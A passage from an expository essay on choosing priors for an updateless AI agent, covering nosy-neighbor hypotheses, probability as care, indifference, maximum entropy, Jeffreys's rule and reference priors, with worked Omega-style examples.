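A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent could already handle this case, because its policy could be to find out which candidate is right and then act accordingly. Demski replied with an example in which an AI gives a 50% chance that humans value puppies and a 50% chance that they value rainbows. The AI will learn which is true before it fills the universe with one or the other. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The table gives the expected value of each policy.

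| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the reader is right, and the agent makes whatever humans turn out to value. In the second column, the rainbow hypothesis also assigns value to rainbows in the world where humans prefer puppies. Always making rainbows then has the highest expected value, so the agent makes them even after learning that humans prefer puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

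Candidate priors can interfere with each other in the same way. Suppose P2 assigns probability 1 to a being that will give the agent 1,000 units of utility if its policy is to destroy something worth 100 units upon learning that P1 is the human prior. P1 assigns probability 0 to any such being. With even weights on the two candidates, the policy is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 450 units. The agent therefore destroys the object once it learns that P1 is the human prior, even though P1 rules out the being.

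Demski concluded that an agent should update on which prior is the right one, even if it is updateless about other things. Soto doubted that this exception is safe, because the beliefs people endorse are one more fact about the world, and a predictor could punish an agent for updating on that fact as easily as on any other. When proving theorems, Demski was willing to assume that no predictor does this, provided the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly if one does.

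By the end of the essay, Demski is asking which prior the builders ought to endorse, rather than which one they have. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai also doubted that priors are purely subjective, and considered it part of philosophy to work out what they should contain. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes an intuition that supports this doubt. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room seems to be making a mistake, unlike someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate. But Matolcsi finds no formal prior that satisfactorily explains why this would be a mistake.

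### Probability as a degree of care

Dai had earlier considered a different basis for the prior in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which asks what the weights on possible worlds mean before an agent has observed anything. If only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one, the agent has no information about how that world was selected. If all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in, it has no reason to favour any of them, yet it can't weight them all equally. If some worlds are more real than others, their degrees of reality seem arbitrary.

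Dai leaned towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that the weights represent how much the agent cares about each one. These weights may be arbitrary too, but that is easier to accept in a value than in a belief. Dai also considered whether evolution might have given people a sensible prior. But if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it must have had a prior of its own, and the same question arises about that prior.

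Interpreting the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each world suits an updateless agent, which multiplies the probability of each world by the utility of what happens there. Doubling a world's probability and halving all the utilities in it would not change the ranking of policies, so we can't tell from the agent's choices how much of a world's weight is belief and how much is care. On this view, an agent that sees a coin land heads has learned which branch it is in, but has no reason to care less about the other one.

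A reader asked why, if the weights are a matter of preference, people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Dai answered that people don't have such preferences and can't adopt them at will, just as they wouldn't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. Dai asked the reader to imagine a watertight argument that every possible world is real. Someone who accepted it but still wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets may already care more about simple, orderly worlds. *PSA*, a later forum post, objects that probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. If they are preferences, as Dai holds, some disagreements among an agent's builders about its prior would be disagreements about values, which no evidence about the world can settle.

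### Learning the user's prior

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai told Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, that it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy thought that it clearly was subjective. Agents with a particular prior are likely to do well in the kinds of universe to which it gives high probability, and no prior is best in every universe.

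Kosoy proposes that an AI should learn its user's prior. Because learning requires a prior too, the AI would start with one that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. There are several ways to measure description length, but Kosoy expects the reasonable ones to lead to similar results. Kosoy calls two priors equivalent if neither ever gives a hypothesis more than some fixed multiple of the probability the other gives it.

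Such a multiple matters more to an updateless agent. Priors that give tails probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 differ by at most a factor of ten, but in the mugging with the $1,000 prize, one leads the agent to pay and the other to refuse. If the AI also chose its whole policy using the starting prior, it could run into the problem with puppies and rainbows, where it would learn its user's prior correctly but still act to benefit worlds where the user's prior was different.

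### Priors from attitudes to risk

The uniqueness thesis holds that each body of evidence justifies exactly one set of beliefs, and philosophers who reject it are called permissivists. One permissivist, Richard Pettigrew, derives priors from people's attitudes to the risk of being wrong. Pettigrew's *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020) begins with an agent that has no evidence. The agent can't choose a prior by expected accuracy, because computing an expectation already requires probabilities.

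Pettigrew's rule doesn't require probabilities. For each option, the agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, multiplies the value of each by a weight that depends only on its rank, and adds up the results. It chooses the option with the highest total. Here the options are priors, and each outcome is the prior's accuracy in one possible world.

Suppose there are three worlds, and a cautious agent gives weights of 0.2 to the best outcome, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.5 to the worst. The rule then recommends a probability of one third for each world. This prior is equally accurate whichever world is real, while favouring one world would reduce accuracy in the worst case. A bolder agent with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should use those numbers as its probabilities. The rule doesn't specify which world gets which number, so six priors are equally good. If all the weights must be positive,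 every world gets a positive probability, so no branch is excluded from the calculation at the start.

Schwarz objects in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* that the cautious agent could not learn from experience. If the first 17 birds someone sees on an island are all green, the next one is probably green too, but a prior that gives every possible sequence of colours the same probability makes all colours equally likely for the eighteenth bird. An updateless agent with this prior could not improve its predictions with a policy that took the earlier birds into account.

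A bolder agent could choose a prior that lets it learn from the birds. But it could just as well choose a rearranged version, under which 17 green birds are strong evidence that the next will be blue. Schwarz concludes that a rational prior has to favour worlds with regular patterns, and that this preference can't come from concerns about accuracy and risk.

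## Deriving weights from symmetry: indifference, maximum entropy and Jeffreys's rule

Pettigrew's cautious agent gives each of three worlds a probability of one third because of its attitude to risk. The principle of indifference, a much older rule named by the economist John Maynard Keynes, gives the same answer without any assumption about risk. When a designer lists n alternatives and knows of no reason to favour any of them, the principle assigns each a probability of 1/n. The even prior on the two coins in the drawer is an example.

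The argument for the rule appeals to symmetry. If nothing the designer knows distinguishes coin A from coin B, swapping their labels leaves the problem unchanged, so it should leave the prior unchanged too. Only equal probabilities stay the same after the swap.

### The cube factory

The probabilities that indifference assigns depend on how the designer divides up the possibilities. In an example that Kass and Wasserman repeat, life around the star Sirius has a probability of one half if the alternatives are "life" and "no life", but one third if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". Kass and Wasserman don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because scientists can use judgement to choose a level of detail that suits the question. The designer of an updateless agent has less to guide that choice, because one prior has to serve for every question the agent will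 face.

A continuous quantity has no list of alternatives to count, so the natural extension is a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to ranges of equal size. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* illustrates a problem with this using an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and therefore volumes between 0 and 8 cm³. A uniform prior on length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm, since such sides take up half the range of lengths. But the same cubes have volumes below 1 cm³, an eighth of the range of volumes, so a uniform prior on volume gives 1/8.

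This difference can change what an updateless agent does. Suppose Omega uses the cube instead of a coin. If the side is longer than 1 cm, Omega asks for $100. If it is shorter, Omega pays $500 to an agent that would have paid the $100. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of a short side exceeds 1/6. An agent with a uniform prior on length values the policy of paying at $200, while an agent with a uniform prior on volume values it at −$25. So the first agent pays and the second refuses, even after both have measured the cube.

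### Bertrand's chord and Jaynes's straws

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? Bertrand gave three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and make all directions from it equally likely. A third of the directions give a long chord, so the answer is 1/3.
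- Make all distances between the chord and the centre equally likely. The chord is long if the distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Make all positions of the chord's midpoint inside the circle equally likely. The midpoints of long chords fill a smaller circle with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the puzzle had a single correct answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he accepted that people's intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable, and proposed applying indifference to whole problems instead. If two problems look the same to someone who knows only what the puzzle states, that person should give them the same solution. The puzzle doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so changing any of these should make no difference to the answer.

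Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle of radius R. Let r be the distance from the centre to the midpoint of the chord a straw makes. Because orientation doesn't matter, the probability density of the midpoint can depend only on r. Because size doesn't matter, the chords inside a smaller circle with the same centre must follow a scaled-down version of the same distribution. The probability that r is less than aR must then be a^q for some positive q, which excludes the distribution behind Bertrand's answer of 1/3. The answer of 1/2 corresponds to q = 1, and 1/4 to q = 2. If someone shifts the circle slightly, the same straws make different chords, and these must also follow the same distribution. Only q = 1 satisfies this condition, so the answer is 1/2.

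Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes attributed the match to the throwers' lack of skill, since someone who can't reliably hit a circle can't produce different patterns on neighbouring circles either.

*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) shows that the same symmetries also lead to Bertrand's other answers. Suppose someone throws darts and draws the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If the circle moves slightly, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. The condition that position doesn't matter now gives q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. If someone instead spins a needle at the centre to choose a point on the edge, then spins it again there to choose a direction, the answer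 is 1/3. The symmetries give equations only after someone has specified how to select a chord. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that rotational symmetry alone allows any answer from 0 to 1.

Neither Jaynes nor Drory discusses updateless agents, but Drory's objection seems especially serious for them. The straw experiment uses a real, observable method of selection. A prior over whole worlds has no such method, and Dai's agent knows nothing about how its world was selected. Jaynes also admitted that the approach didn't work for every problem. For example, if all we know is that a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 under a uniform prior on the share of wine, but 1/3 under a uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine. Jaynes suspected that this puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no solution could respect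 all its symmetries.

### Maximum entropy

Indifference doesn't tell a designer what to do with partial information, such as the average of a quantity. Jaynes's main proposal for such cases was to maximise entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a distribution expresses. For probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain, and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. The maximum entropy rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the information. With no information, this gives all outcomes equal weight, as indifference does.

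Suppose a designer knows only that a die's average roll is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The problem is to maximise H under two constraints: the six probabilities must add up to 1, and Σ i pᵢ must equal 4.5. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, the condition for a maximum is

−log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λi = 0

so pᵢ is proportional to e^(λi). Each face is therefore more likely than the one below it by the same factor, e^λ. A numerical search shows that the average is 4.5 when λ is about 0.371, which makes this factor about 1.45.

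| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

A die that always lands on 4 or 5, with equal probability, also has an average of 4.5. But its entropy is only 0.69, compared with 1.61 for the distribution in the table, so choosing it would rule out four faces without evidence.

Kass and Wasserman describe two problems with the rule, both from a critique by Teddy Seidenfeld. The first is the same problem as in the Sirius example. Someone looking at a die on a table can usually see one or two of its side faces and note whether their spots add up to less than, exactly or more than the number on top. There are 14 possible combinations of top face and comparison, and with no other information the rule gives each a probability of 1/14. Three of these combinations have a 6 on top, but only one has a 1, because every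 side face is higher than 1. The rule therefore makes a 6 three times as likely as a 1, although nobody has learned anything about the die.

Maximum entropy can also conflict with Bayes's rule. If the average roll of a die is constrained to be 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. Suppose the designer then learns that a roll was odd. Bayes's rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of one third each. But if the designer adds "odd" as another constraint and maximises entropy again, the probabilities are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the average must still be 3.5. So an agent can reach different posteriors depending on whether its designer builds a fact in as a constraint or the agent learns it and updates.

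For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum, and its value depends on the choice of variable. In the cube factory, maximising entropy over distributions of length gives a uniform prior on length, and maximising it over distributions of volume gives a uniform prior on volume. The answers are 1/2 and 1/8 again. The usual remedy is to measure entropy relative to a base density m:

H = −∫ π(x) log [π(x)/m(x)] dx

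A change of variable multiplies π and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But without constraints, the prior with the highest entropy is m itself, so the designer has to choose a prior before using the rule to find one. Kass and Wasserman call this "rather circular". Jaynes suggested choosing the base density by symmetry, but this leads back to the dispute over straws and darts.

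### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Jeffreys published a general rule that gives consistent results when the variable changes. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to a small change in a parameter θ:

I(θ) = E[(d/dθ log p(x|θ))²]

The Fisher information I(θ) is an average over the data x that θ would produce. When I(θ) is large, data can easily distinguish θ from nearby values. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). With several parameters, Fisher information is a matrix. The entry for two parameters is the average product of the log-likelihood's derivatives with respect to each, and the prior is proportional to the square root of the matrix's determinant.

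According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys usually calculated these priors by approximating the distance between the data distributions for neighbouring parameter values. The prior can therefore be seen as uniform on a scale where equal steps are equally easy to detect.

To see why the prior survives a change of variable, let φ be another way of expressing θ. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so

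√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

Any probability density changes by the factor |dθ/dφ| when someone switches from θ to φ, and the density given by Jeffreys's rule changes by the same factor. Two statisticians who apply the rule separately, one to θ and the other to φ, will therefore have the same prior.

For a coin with probability θ of heads, the derivative of the log-likelihood is 1/θ after heads and −1/(1 − θ) after tails. Heads has probability θ and tails 1 − θ, so the average square is

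I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

Flipping the coin n times multiplies this by n, which doesn't affect the shape of the prior. The square root is θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), which has the shape of a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Compared with a uniform prior, it gives more weight to coins that nearly always land the same way. For example, the probability that θ is below 0.1 is about 0.20 instead of 0.10.

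The cube factory problem still has no answer under this rule, because the prior depends on what data someone will collect, and the problem leaves that out. The prior is uniform on length if they measure the side with an error of constant size, and uniform on volume if they measure the volume that way.

### Ten failures in ten trials

Suppose a process with an unknown chance of success fails ten times in a row. Under a Beta(α, β) prior, the probability of success on the next trial is α/(α + β + 10). This is 1/12, or about 0.083, under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and 0.5/11, or about 0.045, under Jeffreys's prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2). An agent offered a ticket that costs $1 and pays $15 on success would buy it under the uniform prior, where the ticket is worth $1.25, but not under Jeffreys's, where it is worth $0.68.

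An updateless agent may also need the prior probability that all ten trials fail, which is 1/11, or about 0.09, under the uniform prior and about 0.18 under Jeffreys's. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if there is at least one success, and pays $800 after ten failures if the agent would have paid. The policy of paying is worth about −$18 under the uniform prior and about $59 under Jeffreys's, so after a success an agent with the uniform prior refuses to pay and one with Jeffreys's prior pays. Ghosh (2011) notes in *Objective Priors* that the choice of default prior may not matter for very large samples, but more data would not resolve this disagreement, because updateless agents still weigh the two branches by their prior probabilities.

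### Why Jeffreys rejected the general rule for location and scale

Jeffreys made exceptions to his general rule, including for a normal distribution with unknown mean μ (location) and standard deviation σ (scale). The Fisher information matrix has 1/σ² and 2/σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys instead applied the rule to each parameter separately, which gives a constant prior for μ and a prior proportional to 1/σ for σ, so the joint prior is proportional to 1/σ. Both joint priors are improper, but they lead to different conclusions.

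Jeffreys preferred 1/σ because his general rule gives a result he found unacceptable when there are several means. Suppose a scientist has 30 observations from groups that share the same σ but have different means. Estimating more means should leave less information about σ, which should make the estimate of each mean less certain. Degrees of freedom measure this information, and fewer of them give wider intervals. With the prior 1/σ, there are 29 degrees of freedom for one mean and 20 for ten. The general rule gives 30 in both cases, so for the same sample mean and estimate of spread, the scientist would be equally certain whether estimating one mean or ten. Jeffreys therefore judged that location and scale should be independent in the prior.

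Symmetry does not settle the choice between the two priors, because shifting and rescaling the data can be combined in either order, and each prior is unchanged under a different order. Kass and Wasserman report that statisticians generally prefer 1/σ, partly because it leads to better decisions and more accurate intervals. Jeffreys's exception therefore depends on a judgement about results, which a designer can't make by applying the rule mechanically.

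### How the prior depends on the experiment

Fisher information is an average over data that an experiment could produce, so Jeffreys's prior depends on the experiment. Suppose that instead of flipping a coin a fixed number of times, someone flips it until it has landed heads r times. The expected number of flips is r/θ. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show that for one parameter, the new prior is the old one multiplied by the square root of the expected number of observations. Here it is proportional to

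θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This prior gives extra weight to coins that rarely land heads, because the experiment would collect more data on them. As the probability of heads approaches zero, the weight grows so fast that its total is infinite, so the prior is improper.

Suppose two scientists each see three heads in 12 flips. The first planned to flip 12 times, and the second planned to stop at the third head. Their likelihoods are the same apart from a constant, but under Jeffreys's rule the posterior mean for θ is 0.27 for the first and 0.24 for the second. This violates the likelihood principle, which holds that experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes this as a key limitation of the rule.

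The order of the experiments can matter too. Suppose a scientist sees two heads in ten planned flips, then keeps flipping until the next head, which takes four more flips. If the scientist starts with Jeffreys's prior for the first experiment and updates on all the data, the posterior mean for the probability of heads is 0.23. If the experiments had come in the opposite order, the scientist would have started with Jeffreys's prior for the other one, and the posterior mean would have been 0.21.

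Some statisticians defend this dependence. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) treats a default prior as describing how informative the data are likely to be about different parameter values, which depends on the experiment. It proposes calculating a single Jeffreys prior for all the experiments together, which removes the effect of order but requires the statistician to know which experiments to include. In the paper's test, the resulting probabilities matched long-run frequencies much more accurately.

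### When the policy chooses the experiment

Sun and Berger assume a known stopping rule, so their statistician can work out the prior before analysing the data. An updateless agent, however, decides when to stop flipping a coin as part of its policy. It needs a prior to choose that policy, but it can't derive one from Jeffreys's rule until the policy has set the stopping rule.

Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs involving the same coin. In job 1 it watches one flip and earns $12 if the coin's chance of heads is below one half. In job 2 it uses a device that flips the coin twice and reports only whether both flips were heads, and it earns $10 if the chance of heads is above one half.

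For job 1, Jeffreys's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which gives each side a probability of one half. For job 2, the observable event is two heads, which has probability θ², so the rule puts the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on θ² instead. The coin's chance of heads, θ, is below one half when θ² is below one quarter, which has a probability of one third under this prior. The table shows what each job is worth under each prior.

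| Policy | Prior from job 1 | Prior from job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take job 1 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Take job 2 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Each job is the better choice under the prior it generates, so the agent could justify either. Looking for a policy that is best under its own prior therefore does not settle the choice. If the jobs exchange their bets, so that job 1 pays $10 if the chance is above one half and job 2 pays $12 if it is below, neither job is best under its own prior. Under job 1's prior, job 1 is worth $5 and job 2 is worth $6. Under job 2's prior, job 1 is worth $6.67 and job 2 is worth $4.

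### Fixing a standard experiment

The designer could avoid the circularity by choosing one standard experiment, such as a single flip, and using its Jeffreys prior whatever the agent does. The prior would then be the same for every policy, and the order of the data would no longer matter. This would also fit Jeffreys's later view of priors as conventions.

However, the designer would have to choose the standard without help from the rule. Single flips and the device from job 2 both provide evidence about the coin, but they give different priors, much as length and volume do in the cube factory. For a coin, the single flip seems more natural. For a general-purpose agent, the designer might choose a fixed period of watching through the agent's sensors without acting. But some features of the world only show up when the agent intervenes. If watching provides no information about one of the parameters,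 the determinant is zero everywhere and the rule gives no usable prior. The rule also doesn't help with a finite list of hypotheses, such as heads and tails in the original mugging. For these, Jeffreys used the principle of indifference.

Even a suitable standard experiment might give a poor prior for comparing policies. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that default priors are at least as much tools for inference as beliefs about the world, and should come with instructions about which inferences they suit. Their example is the standard Cauchy distribution, a common default for testing whether a treatment has an effect. Suppose a type of corn grows to an average of 2 metres, and a scientist uses this prior for the effect, in metres, of a new fertiliser. The prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that the fertiliser will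 raise the average to at least 8 metres. After an ordinary harvest, the scientist can soon dismiss this possibility. An updateless agent with the same prior would still give the branches with giant corn their original weight if its policy after an ordinary harvest affected its payoff in those branches.

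## Choosing the prior that data can most easily override: reference priors

A scientist can start with a prior that favors giant corn, because an ordinary harvest soon overrides it. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed a general rule for choosing priors that data can easily override. The rule selects the prior that leaves the most to learn from the data, called the reference prior. In *Reference Analysis*, Bernardo (2005) borrows a comparison with juries. A court picks jurors with no connection to the case so that the testimony outweighs anything they already believed.

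### Measuring how far data move the posterior

Bernardo's rule needs a measure of how much an observation changes an agent's probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a posterior p and a prior q over the same hypotheses, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ_θ p(θ) log [p(θ)/q(θ)]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

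In the drawer with coins A and B, one head moves an even prior to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The posterior's divergence from the prior is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A tail moves the prior equally far the other way, so the expected information from one flip is also 0.28 bits. Under the prior that puts 0.9 on A, a head gives 0.24 bits and a tail gives 0.06. Heads has a probability of 0.26 under this prior, so the expected information is only 0.10 bits, less than under the even prior.

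In general, the expected information is the divergence for each observation x, weighted by the probability m(x) that the prior gives to x:

I(π) = Σ_x m(x) D(π(θ|x)‖π(θ))

### Repeating the experiment without limit

Bernardo imagines repeating the whole experiment k times, finds the prior that maximises the expected information, and lets k grow without limit. Suppose the drawer instead holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. For one flip, the prior with the highest expected information gives the two-headed coin a probability of 0.6. As the number of flips grows, the best probability approaches 0.5. Bernardo uses the limit so that the prior doesn't depend on the number of flips.

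With a finite list of hypotheses that data can distinguish, unlimited data identify the true one. The expected information from the data then approaches the prior's entropy, which is largest when all the hypotheses are equally probable. The rule therefore gives the same prior as the principle of indifference for such lists, and assigns probability one half to each side of Omega's coin.

A continuous quantity is harder, because learning a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits under any smooth prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, avoid the problem by comparing priors through differences. Let I_k be the expected information from k repetitions. A reference prior π must satisfy

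lim_(k→∞) [I_k(π) − I_k(p)] ≥ 0

for every rival prior p, after the statistician restricts both to the same bounded range and rescales them. The condition must hold for every such range. A further requirement rules out improper priors that lead to badly behaved posteriors.

For one parameter, Berger and colleagues also give a formula. Let π* be almost any convenient starting prior, x^(k) the data from k repetitions, and θ₀ any fixed value inside the range. Under mild conditions,

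f_k(θ) = exp{∫ p(x^(k)|θ) log π*(θ|x^(k)) dx^(k)}

π(θ) = lim_(k→∞) f_k(θ)/f_k(θ₀)

Each data set that could arise if θ were the true value gives a posterior with some density at θ. The formula for f_k(θ) averages the logarithms of these densities and then exponentiates the average. The result is large where data will eventually determine θ precisely, so the reference prior puts more weight there.

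The limit also makes the calculation possible. For a finite k, the best prior satisfies a similar equation, but with its own posterior in place of the one from π*, so a statistician would need to know the prior already in order to calculate it. With unlimited data, different priors lead to nearly the same posterior, so the statistician can use π* in place of the unknown prior.

For a coin with probability θ of heads, the posterior after many flips is close to a bell curve with standard deviation √(θ(1 − θ)/k). Its height at the centre is proportional to √k/√(θ(1 − θ)). Dividing by f_k(θ₀) cancels √k and leaves

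π(θ) ∝ θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2)

This is Jeffreys's prior for the coin. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved that the two rules agree for one-parameter models that meet certain regularity conditions, which roughly ensure that the posterior approaches a bell curve. The formula also covers models that break those conditions. For example, if the data are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, the reference prior is proportional to 1/θ.

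A designer who already knows something can restrict the candidate priors to those that fit that knowledge. For example, if a quantity only shifts the data up or down, as the mean of a normal distribution does, fixing the prior's own mean and variance makes the reference prior a normal distribution.

When the algebra is too hard, a computer can simulate data for each value of θ and average the logarithms. Bernardo says in a recorded conversation, *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), that this is easy for one or two parameters but that the computation may become unmanageable with more. *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks* (Baillie, 2025) uses a neural network to define a family of priors and searches that family for a good approximation to the reference prior. The method can also impose constraints that ensure the prior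 is proper. Such methods still start from a complete statistical model, so an agent's designer would first have to write down how every hypothesis about the world generates observations.

### Ranking the unknowns

With several parameters, Bernardo's rule requires the statistician to say which quantity matters most. The procedure for two parameters has three steps:

1. Hold the quantity of interest fixed and find the reference prior for the other parameter.
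2. Average over the other parameter with those weights, which leaves a model with one unknown.
3. Find the reference prior for that unknown, and multiply the two priors together.

With more parameters, the statistician ranks all of them and works up from the least important.

Suppose the mean μ of a normal distribution matters more than its standard deviation σ. When μ is fixed, the reference prior for σ is proportional to 1/σ. The prior for μ is constant because how precisely data can determine μ does not depend on its value. The joint prior is therefore proportional to 1/σ, which Jeffreys preferred to the result of his general rule. The joint prior is the same if σ matters more.

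Now suppose the quantity of interest is the ratio φ = μ/σ. With n observations, the standard error of an estimate of φ is about √((1 + φ²/2)/n), which is three times as large at φ = 4 as at φ = 0. The reference prior gives less weight to values that data reveal less precisely. In terms of φ and σ it is proportional to

(1 + φ²/2)^(−1/2) σ^(−1)

At any given σ, this prior gives φ = 4 a third of the density it gives φ = 0. The prior 1/σ, rewritten in terms of φ and σ, gives them equal density. Using 1/σ for both questions leads to the marginalisation paradox, in which two apparently valid calculations from the same data disagree.

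An example from the Galápagos Islands, put to Bernardo in the 1980s, shows how large the difference can be. Zoologists examine 225 turtles on an isolated island and find that all of them differ from mainland turtles in the same way. Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the question is how many have the trait, the reference prior gives each number from 0 to 10,000 the same probability. If the question is whether all of them have it, the reference prior gives "all" a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among the remaining numbers.

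| Question of interest | Prior probability that all have the trait | Probability after 225 turtles |
|---|---|---|
| How many turtles have it? | 0.0001 | 0.023 |
| Do all the turtles have it? | 0.5 | 0.996 |

Bernardo accepts this dependence because the zoologists can say which question they are asking. But suppose Omega asks an updateless agent for $100 if any turtle lacks the trait, and pays it $1,000 if all have the trait and the agent would have paid otherwise. The policy of paying is worth about −$99.89 under the first prior and $450 under the second.

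In this game, only the second question affects the money, so a designer might choose the second prior. But an updateless agent must use the same prior in every game it may meet, so it has no single parameter to put first.

### The search for an overall prior

Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, look for one prior that works reasonably well for many questions, which is closer to what an updateless agent needs. In one of their examples, observations fall into 1,000 categories with unknown shares. If one category's share is the quantity of interest, its reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has a mean of 1/2. Repeating this for every category gives expected shares that add up to 500 instead of 1. An agent that used these separate priors to value bets would be willing to pay $0.40 per category for a ticket that pays $1 if the next observation falls in that category,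 so it would spend $400 on all the tickets and collect $1.

A joint prior avoids this contradiction, but Jeffreys's general rule gives a poor one, which in effect adds half an observation to every category. Suppose two of three real observations fall in one category and the third falls in another. The posterior gives those two categories a combined expected share of only 4/503, or 0.8%, because the 998 empty categories have 499 imaginary observations between them. Berger and colleagues write that they know of no example with several parameters in which they would recommend Jeffreys's general rule.

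They propose three other methods. The simplest is to use the shared reference prior when every natural parameter has the same one, as the mean and standard deviation do. The second is to choose the candidate prior whose posteriors have the smallest average divergence from the separate reference posteriors, summed over the quantities of interest. For the 1,000 categories, this second method adds only about 0.001 of an observation to each, so the two categories with data have expected shares of about 0.5 and 0.25. For the normal distribution, it gives 1/σ even when μ/σ is one of the quantities of interest.

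The third method treats the amount to add to each category as another unknown and finds a reference prior for it. This prior depends on how much data the statistician plans to collect. By the paper's approximation, the median amount is 0.001 for three planned observations and 0.01 for 30. An updateless agent chooses when to stop observing, so this dependence makes the method circular in the same way as Jeffreys's rule.

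The second method avoids that circle, but someone still has to supply the list of quantities, their relative importance and the family of candidate priors. It also judges priors by their posteriors, whereas an updateless agent relies on the weights of the branches. With 0.001 added to each category, the prior probability that the first two observations match is about 50%, but with half an observation added it is 0.3%. If Omega pays $1,000 on a match and asks for $100 otherwise, an agent with the first prior pays the $100, while an agent with the second refuses. The smaller addition gives more sensible estimates after three observations, but that is not a reason to give the matching branch a weight of 50%.

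Averaging the reference priors for different questions doesn't reliably help either. For a pair of related measurements, Berger and colleagues report that the ordinary average of two standard priors performs worse than either prior alone. The geometric average, which multiplies the two priors and takes the square root, performs well enough that they recommend it. An agent takes the ordinary average when it gives each of two candidate priors an even chance of being right, as in Demski's example with P1 and P2.

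Other statisticians were interested but not fully satisfied. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) objects that the new methods barely resemble Bernardo's original approach, which typically gives a unique answer to a clearly stated problem. In *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), the three statisticians agree that their paper is closer to brainstorming, and say that after many years they had admitted to themselves that "we were not going to find the general solution".

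### Guarding against the worst case

Data compression provides a second justification for maximising expected information. A code designed for predicted probabilities m(x) uses about −log₂ m(x) bits to record the observation x. When θ is the true hypothesis, a code designed for θ would use fewer bits on average, and the expected difference is the divergence of m(x) from the true probabilities p(x|θ).

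For one flip of either the fair coin or the two-headed one, the extra length depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior probability of the two-headed coin | Extra bits if the coin is fair | Extra bits if it is two-headed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

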